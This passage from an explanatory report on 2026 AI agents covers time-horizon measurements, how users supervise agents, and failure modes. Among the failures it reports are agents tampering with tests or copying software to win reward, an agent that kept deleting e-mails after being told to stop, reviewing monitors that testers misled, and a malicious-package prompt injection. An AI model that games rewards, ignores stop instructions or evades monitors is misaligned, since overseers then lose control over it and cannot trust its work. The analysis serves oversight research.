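In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of the time, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up, though the estimated rate depends on the tasks and the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks. On the new set, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old one. Counting only from 2024, they had doubled every 89 days on the new set. The change of tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and cut that of one GPT-4 version from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

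In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with just over threefold if it doubled every seven months.

The 27-hour figure is much less certain than the trend, because very long tasks are scarce and expensive. In January, METR had only 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements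 above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the exact number literally. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from those 12 hours, they would have reached almost 70 hours by November, far above the 27 that METR reported. The gap doesn't show that progress slowed, because METR had changed the tasks and the earlier estimate was so uncertain. But a growth curve drawn through figures from different sets of tasks would be misleading.

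*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, reworked METR's data to include the uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Counting failed human attempts also raised the horizons by 28–47%, because someone giving up after ten hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that.

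The doubling time is more reliable because many errors cancel. If METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people were all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that grow with the length of the task would not cancel. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are.

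Some doublings of the time horizon also represent more progress than others. METR fits its curve by assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so progress in those years probably looks faster than it was. This can't explain the growth since then, which has all been beyond 30 minutes.

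### Work that is hard to check

METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement and provide no quick feedback. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

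Models are getting better at designing tests, though. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful. Perhaps a design can meet a minimum standard without being one that METR would want to run.

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it showed poor judgment about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It also said that its tests were too easy to establish the model's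 upper limit.

Training is a likely reason for the difference. Agents learn to repair software through reinforcement learning on tests that a computer can run thousands of times, but no such test exists for a good research question. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found faster improvement on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch cautioned that progress may not have accelerated as much on work whose results are harder to verify.

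A 27-hour horizon is limited evidence that AI can pursue complex goals alone. Before an agent starts one of METR's long tasks, somebody has chosen a worthwhile problem, described it precisely and decided what counts as success. In a real project of that length, those decisions may be the hardest part.

### Reliability over many steps

Long tasks are difficult partly because they offer more chances to fail. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the job, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step task 37% of the time, and raising the per-step rate to 99.9% would increase that to 90%.

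The small agent from the previous section that learned to operate a web application roughly followed this pattern. Its 40% success rate on three-step chains implies about 74% per step. At that rate, it would complete 22% of five-step chains and 5% of ten-step chains, close to the 20% and 6.7% it achieved.

Mistakes matter less if an agent can notice and repair them. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that errs on 0.1% of steps and fixes none. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

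The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to time in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Ord's model assumes that the risk of failure is constant for every hour of human work that a task contains. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

P(success) = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

An agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed on a quarter of 54-hour tasks. By the same equation, it would succeed on 80% of tasks that take about 8.7 hours and 99% of tasks that take about 23 minutes.

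METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than this model predicts. Kwa and colleagues found that they are about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons, whereas a constant risk would make them about a third as long. If the one-fifth ratio holds for the newest models, one with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about five hours at 80%. The table compares Ord's model with METR's type of curve for GPT-5, using the two horizons METR reported in 2025.

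| Length of task | Success if the risk per hour is constant | Success on a curve through GPT-5's two horizons |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| About 9 hours | 6% | 24% |

As tasks got longer, GPT-5's success rate fell more gradually than it would have if the risk of failure were constant throughout a task. It failed more often on short tasks and less often on long ones than a constant risk would predict. The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, six attempts at a task would all have the same result in only about one in 32 tasks.

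Failure therefore depends more on the particular task than on bad luck. Running the agent again will help with some tasks, but it will fail many others every time. A user who knows which tasks an agent handles well can rely on it for longer ones than its average suggests, but someone who judges by length alone will see it fail unexpectedly on some short tasks.

The 99% horizon matters most to anybody who wants to leave results unchecked, but it is also the least certain. METR does not publish one. Measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The formulas for estimating it also give different results. For a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of 23 minutes, while a curve with the same slope as GPT-5's gives about six. Both are extrapolations, but they suggest that a model with an even chance of completing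 a software task that takes more than three working days may be almost certain to succeed only on tasks that take minutes.

### Agents on real work

Some of the best evidence from everyday work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 18 November. It reported that, without further help, agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff delegated to them, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs trained models.

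OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), an earlier post in the series, reports on longer tasks. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The agent didn't finish those tasks alone, even though they count as successes for the team.

OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the 46% success rate on much shorter tasks, because that rate is for AI working without human direction.

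OpenAI's numbers are less exact than they look. In the September post, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, task lengths were estimates of how long a person would take, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. METR bases most of its task lengths on timed human attempts and scores the agents automatically. But OpenAI's tasks are ones that people needed done, which is a major advantage over benchmarks.

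Running a business is a harder test because the work goes on for weeks and customers keep changing the situation. In 2025 Anthropic let an agent run a small shop for its employees. Toner recounts in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that the agent sometimes invented payment account details, so it could not receive the money. When employees asked for tungsten cubes, it started selling metal objects without checking what they cost, and lost money on them. It also told one person that it would be waiting by the shop in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

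Looking up a price takes a minute or two, well within the model's horizon. The agent failed because nothing in the situation indicated that it should look up the price then. Models have improved greatly since, so the trial is weak evidence of how often current agents would make such mistakes. But METR's tasks have complete instructions and automatic scoring, so they would not reveal this kind of failure in any model.

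### Do benchmark horizons exaggerate?

The writer Ramez Naam believes that METR's tests overstate how long a task AI can finish in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons measured inside OpenAI and Google with estimates of how the same models would do on METR's tests. The estimates are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, they are 33 times the horizon measured inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. For the best models of 1 September 2026, the estimate was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's central figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

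The factor of 133 is probably too high. Naam's 26.7 hours is an extrapolated horizon at 80% success, but it almost equals the 27 hours that METR later reported at 50%. With METR's usual ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, the 80% horizon would be about five hours, which is still 25 times as long as 12 minutes.

The gap narrows further at 50% success. OpenAI's 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon between two and three hours, so METR's 27 hours is nine to fourteen times as long. Part of the gap may come from comparing different companies' models. Anthropic has published less about its internal results, so Naam could use little of its data. One objection to the argument is that Anthropic may be far ahead.

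A larger part of the gap between METR's and OpenAI's figures may come from whose hours each counts. METR times people who are new to a project, as a freelancer would be. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A job that takes a maintainer two hours could therefore count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who already know the code, this difference alone could explain the gap at 50%. It isn't clear that they do, and Kwa and colleagues looked at only a few repairs.

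Naam's critics have also raised the problem of impossible tasks. At least one person had completed each task in METR's original set. Nobody checks workplace tasks this way before giving them to an agent, and some rest on a mistake or ask for something that can't be done. If a quarter of delegated tasks were like this, a perfect agent would succeed 75% of the time. It would then have no 80% horizon at any length, even though its 50% horizon might be very long. This could explain why Naam finds such a wide gap at 80%.

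Agents do have real trouble with messy tasks, however. Kwa and colleagues scored the messiness of their longer tasks using 16 features of difficult real-world work, such as limited resources and surroundings that change during the task. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. METR has also found that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. A code fix may pass its tests and still be unfit to use because it is badly documented or doesn't suit the rest of the program. These findings support Naam's main point, that nobody should read a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of an employee's ordinary work.

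Naam's claim about slow growth is weaker. Kwa and colleagues found that AI improved at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks, though it did worse on the messy ones. OpenAI's figures also suggest rapid growth in the 50% success horizon. If success on its tasks falls with length as gradually as GPT-5's did in METR's tests, the rise in success from 23% to 46% between March and November implies that the horizon became about 3.6 times as long. That is a doubling roughly every four months, close to METR's figure of 3.6 months. The estimate is rough because staff may have delegated harder work as the agents improved, which would mean the horizon grew faster.

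Both trends could be real. If AI fails many short tasks because the requests are impossible or muddled, the 80% horizon will grow slowly while the 50% horizon grows fast. A company that wants to hand over work without checking it would then benefit little from the growth in METR's chart, while one that reviews every result could give its agents longer tasks every few months.

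## How much freedom do users give these systems, and how well do they supervise them?

Giving agents longer tasks is safe only if somebody still catches their serious mistakes. Data from 2026 show people letting agents work alone for longer, but in experiments, reviewers missed most of the faults that nothing drew their attention to.

### How long users let agents work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) combines two kinds of data. The company could follow whole sessions of its own coding agent, Claude Code. For agents that customers build on its models, it randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a software tool, such as editing a file or sending a message. The sample covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could not link separate calls into complete jobs.

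A turn in Claude Code lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people went back from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

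Users also gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

Among the sampled tool calls, 73% appeared to have some human involvement. The share was 87% for simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions.

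These figures cover one company's models, and software work accounts for nearly half of the tool calls. Claude assigned the labels, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data to check them. In a separate validation, Claude sometimes labeled human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper limit. The true share could still be higher, because customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

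### Why approvals fall while interruptions rise

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users who answer every request can stop the agent by refusing, so they rarely need to interrupt it. Once they switch to automatic approval, interrupting is the main way to stop it. Interruptions therefore rise somewhat when users approve fewer actions manually, even if they pay no more attention than before.

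Anthropic interprets the change as a move from approving steps to active monitoring. That is plausible, but the data measure how often people interrupted, not how closely they watched. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they supply missing context or corrections in roughly 3% of turns, but nobody knows how many turns needed them.

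The heaviest users may also have been more willing to hand over control from the start. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day, which suggests they were unusually keen on the tool.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Those who gave AI agents more autonomy more often approved actions without looking closely, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. This gives some reason to doubt that they make up for the added autonomy elsewhere, though the survey relies on self-reports and they may still have watched the agent's progress more carefully. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing and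 planning explained 2%.

The agent can limit its own freedom by stopping to ask. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), followed by 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to get approval.

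*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and concluded that agents rarely stop to ask. The two findings are compatible because users in those sessions interrupted only 4.5% of turns, so an agent could ask more often than that and still ask rarely. Neither study shows whether the agents asked at the right moments.

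### Longer runs later in 2026

Since February, OpenAI and Anthropic have both let a second model approve many of the actions that users previously had to approve themselves. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and a separate agent reviews any action that would reach outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed the user's permission under the old arrangement. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way forward in four of those seven cases, so the user had to answer only three requests.

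In August, Anthropic made a similar check, called auto mode, the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m., and it had proposed three code changes by the time it stopped at 5 a.m.

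Users are also delegating larger jobs and running several agents at once. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of Codex users run at least three agents simultaneously at some point each week. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. A model estimated these task lengths from a 0.1% sample of individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their queries, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026).

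Other kinds of agent are harder to study. The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, which documents 30 prominent agents, places chat agents at autonomy levels 1 to 3 and browser agents, which operate websites for their users, at levels 4 and 5. Business agents are at level 1 or 2 while customers design them and at levels 3 to 5 in use. These levels describe the products and give little information about how people supervise them. Outsiders often can't find out more. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the developers of only four of the 30 agents publish safety and evaluation documents specific to the agent.

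### Could models handle more autonomy than they get?

Anthropic claims there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive have made similar arguments. All three companies sell AI and would gain if customers used it more freely, so the evidence needs a close look.

Turn length is weak evidence that agents have unused ability. One argument is that the longest turns last about 42 minutes, while METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours half the time. As Anthropic acknowledges, the two figures are not comparable, because METR counts human working time. An agent five times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in an hour, not much longer than 42 minutes. The median turn is also weak evidence, because many requests need only a short answer.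 The most common specific request in the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied was for help understanding existing code.

Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The models were improving during those months, which could explain both changes. This suggests that users gave the agent more freedom as it got better, but it is unclear whether they gave it less than it could handle.

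The steady growth of the longest turns is somewhat better evidence. If ability were the only limit, turns should have lengthened suddenly with each new model, and they did not. Johnston and colleagues make a related point about Codex. Almost all of OpenAI's staff use it every week. Among people active on Codex or ChatGPT over four weeks, however, only 17.3% of those with organisational accounts and fewer than 1% of those with individual accounts used Codex. These groups can all use similar models, so ability can't explain the differences, but many individual users may have no work that calls for an agent.

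The change of default in August is probably the best evidence because it altered the permissions directly. Runs became nine times longer, so requests for approval had been stopping agents that could have continued. Longer runs do not show whether the extra work was good. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, but those customers chose to adopt it, so auto mode may not have caused the increase. The number of changes also does not measure their quality.

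In the open-source sessions, users saved only 59% of the code that agents wrote. Where the agent had written nearly all the saved code, an automatic scanner found about 3.8 times as many new security flaws per line as in code that people wrote themselves. The sessions differed in other ways, so autonomy may not have caused the whole gap, but longer runs don't guarantee usable work.

None of these data show whether a job that stopped after 45 seconds would have succeeded if the agent had continued. To find out, researchers would have to give agents the same tasks with more and less supervision and count the errors, including those discovered weeks later. A user who needs a model to succeed 99% of the time also has good reason to keep it on jobs far shorter than five hours. The claim of an overhang is therefore credible for coding work that is easy to test and undo, but unproven for most other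 work.

### Supervising work that mostly goes well

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automating routine work turns people into supervisors but also takes away the practice they need to step in when the automation fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this to agents. Human oversight matters most in rare cases that require skill and familiarity with the work, and automation leaves people least prepared for those cases.

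Supervisors can fail through automation bias, which means relying too much on a machine's output and discounting evidence against it. Their attention can also fade while nothing goes wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions on a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

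Automation bias varies in strength. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. The four without evidence all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had little reason to be careful.

In one experiment on agents, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers seemed to become less vigilant during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

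The testers knew they were in a study and were not working on their own projects, so people whose own databases were at risk would probably do better. Anthropic was also defending a change to its product. But the testers would have to be extremely unrepresentative for ordinary users to catch most such commands. Human review also added little to the automatic check. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

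Anthropic also mentions that users approve 97% of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many click without reading. The figure alone is weak evidence, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI's reviewing agent, for example, approves about 99% of the requests it sees, yet in tests it refused 90% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far.

Few people will keep reading every request carefully when dangerous ones are rare. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly, a user spends nearly three hours reading for every dangerous request that turns up.

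A better agent can still be safer overall when its user supervises it less. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 1% of jobs and its user catches half of them, so 0.5% of jobs go wrong unnoticed. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.1% and the user stops checking altogether, only 0.1% go wrong unnoticed. The user is better off unless each missed error does at least five times as much harm as before. That could happen, because people are giving agents larger jobs and more access.

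### Why reviewers miss faults in finished work

Reviewers do little better with finished code if nothing signals a fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, they planted a fault that the automatic checks did not detect. They had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

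Participants found and fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 65 cases they did something beyond the required check, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence of the fault in only 35 cases, and in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

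Participants' confidence was not a reliable sign that the code was correct. In 79% of the cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five.

Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This fits Bainbridge's argument, because supervising the agent depended on being able to do the work without it. One person interviewed beforehand worried that letting AI write everything was making their coding skills rusty.

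The study also suggests that obvious failures and feedback may restore reviewers' attention. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but one of 11 when they had completed a fault-free task in between. The second group contained just six people, so this is only weak evidence that one success can undo the effect of seeing a failure. After participants saw their results from the first three tasks, their success with hidden faults rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but telling reviewers which faults they missed may help too.

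### Comparing the ways to supervise

Developers combine several kinds of supervision. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes how developers begin overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan the work with it, and continue as they verify what it does. Once the agent is working, a person can approve each step, monitor it and interrupt, or review the result.

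| | Approving each step | Monitoring and interrupting | Reviewing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catches best** | A harmful action, before it happens | Work going in the wrong direction or beyond the request | Faults in the finished product |
| **Tends to miss** | Mistakes spread over many harmless-looking steps | Damage done faster than a person can react | Actions that leave no trace in the result |
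| **Success in experiments** | 13.6% of dangerous commands (Anthropic) | Unknown, because usage data don't count missed errors | 39% of hidden faults (Dissanayake and colleagues) |
| **Main cost** | Constant stops, and the user can't leave | Attention for as long as the agent runs | Time to understand work somebody else did |

The two percentages come from different tests, so they don't show that reviewing is three times as good as approving. Reviewing and approving also catch different problems. If an agent reads a file of passwords while repairing a program, the repaired code won't show it. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully checked most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Only 20% of all respondents kept or audited a log of what the agent did.

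Monitoring is suited to catching the mistakes that developers notice most often. In the same survey, 65% of respondents had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Monitoring works only if the agent stops when told to. Yan (2026) recounts that an agent began deleting a safety researcher's e-mails even though she had told it to confirm with her first, and that it continued after she told it to stop.

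Approval seems to work better when requests are few, clear and often worth refusing. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions that averaged about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 scripted actions went beyond the task, for example by reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the actions that overreached. Each request explained the action in plain language, and more than a third were worth questioning, whereas Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command among dozens of technical ones.

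Users of Claude Code also examine some requests more critically than others. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but 3% of its permission requests. Plans come up less often and are easier to compare with what the user wanted.

Letting people set rules in advance did not help in Yan's experiment. One group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the action came up. This group blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead.

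Automatic checks don't get tired as human reviewers do, but they can miss threats. Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's reviewing agent doesn't see what happens inside the sandbox, and that testers managed to mislead it. A model that was hiding its intentions could also make a harmful request look innocent. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that automatic review is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. His example of a threat is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download a second, malicious package before running the tests, which the agent may mistake for a normal part of the job.

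Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action. The company would benefit from looser rules, but the experiments support it on this point. A legal duty of human oversight would achieve little if people met it by clicking through hundreds of requests. The alternative is to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, though identifying these reliably is difficult. If they really make up only 0.8% of actions, a user would face one request for every 125 actions.

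Some experienced users already supervise some actions more closely than others. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for ordinary work but checks every action by hand when the agent can change live systems. An engineer at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

For the agent that repairs invoice dates, the programmer would approve the plan and the final update, and rely on the container and an automatic check for most of the steps in between. The plan is the easiest place to notice that the agent intends to use the customer's time zone when the accounts need the company's. Before the update, she should create an evening invoice for a customer abroad and check the date herself, because rerunning tests the agent has already passed would not reveal the wrong time zone.

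## What goes wrong when a system chooses its own means or changes in use?

One question to the programmer could prevent a misunderstanding such as a wrong time zone on an invoice. Other failures have deeper causes, and each cause needs a different remedy. A stated goal can leave out something that matters, or a system can learn a goal that matched the intended one only during training. A system's outputs can change the data it later learns from, and further learning can alter behaviour that somebody has already tested.

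### Meeting the stated goal but not its purpose

In specification gaming, a system satisfies its stated goal in a way that defeats the purpose. An imagined example is a vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and collects it again. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a real example from a decade earlier, in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. When a system learns such behaviour because it raises the reward in training, researchers call it reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that models also exploit flaws in their task descriptions after release, for example by telling users what they want to hear.

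Training encourages reward hacking when cheating earns an above-average reward. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a repair, earning 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Seven attempts are honest and fail, and the eighth passes by tampering with the tests. The average reward is 0.125, so the dishonest attempt scores +0.875 relative to the average and each honest one scores −0.125. Training on these scores makes tampering more likely. If the task cannot be solved honestly, only cheating can earn a positive score. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that training tasks which allow cheating, or which are impossible without it, cause a disproportionate share of misbehaviour.

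OpenAI found that an agent whose task was to recreate a piece of software instead obtained the original and submitted a copy, which earned a high reward. In its written reasoning, the agent had asked whether this was allowed and then carried on.

More careful scoring helps, but it can't close every gap between the score and the true objective. According to *SpecBench* (2026), Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that almost no proxy (a measurable stand-in for the true objective) is safe from reward hacking. A gap does no harm until a system finds it, but stronger models find more of them. OpenAI also reports that the hacks it sees have become more complex.

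More training doesn't necessarily help either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) put models into small text-based worlds with two scores, an observed reward and a hidden safety score. In several worlds, leading models did well on the observed reward but failed on safety. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. These models settled on a strategy that earned reward before they had found the safe one, so training couldn't reinforce the safe strategy.

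### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

A system can also go wrong when the reward is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns a goal that fits the training examples but differs from the intended one in other situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin.

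During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often missed it and ran skilfully to the end. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent could not learn from the reward which one its developers meant. This wasn't specification gaming, because running past the coin earns nothing.

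Modest variety in the training levels was enough to separate the two goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the training coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere.

The problem is harder to diagnose in language models, where no test is as simple as moving the coin. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Some of its other training tasks had included one. The company discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. Writing to an absent reviewer is more a habit than a goal, but the cause is similar. The same model had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty, which is an example of specification gaming.

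In the text-based worlds, some models scored well on a test of whether they would let people interrupt them, but only because they had misread the situation. Such a test needs to include a case where a safe agent and a confused one would act differently.

### When predictions change what they predict

Perdomo and colleagues gave a mathematical account in 2020 of what they called performative prediction. According to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), they showed that when people base decisions on predictions, the predictions change the data they were meant to predict.

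Consider a lender that charges more interest when it predicts more defaults, and whose higher charges push some borrowers into default. If *p* is the predicted share of defaults and *d* the actual share, let

*d* = 4% + 0.6*p*

Each year the lender retrains its model on the latest results, so one year's actual share becomes the next year's prediction.

| Year | Predicted | Actual | Error (percentage points) |
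|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 7.00% | 2.00 |
| 2 | 7.00% | 8.20% | 1.20 |
| 3 | 8.20% | 8.92% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 8.92% | 9.35% | 0.43 |
| Eventually | 10.00% | 10.00% | 0 |

The model seems to improve every year, while the lender's own charges drive defaults up from 7% to 10%. Defaults would have stayed at 7% if the lender had never retrained the model. Retraining on new outcomes is the usual remedy for concept drift, but here it sustains the feedback loop. Perdomo and colleagues call the end point performatively stable because the predictions match the outcomes they help to cause. If each extra point of predicted defaults caused more than one extra point of actual defaults, the error would grow every year instead.

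Accurate predictions therefore don't prove that a system is doing well. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can match the outcomes it shapes and still have the largest possible error on them. For example, if an event always happens with the predicted probability, a forecast of 50% is correct on average but useless for any single case, while a forecast of 0% is never wrong.

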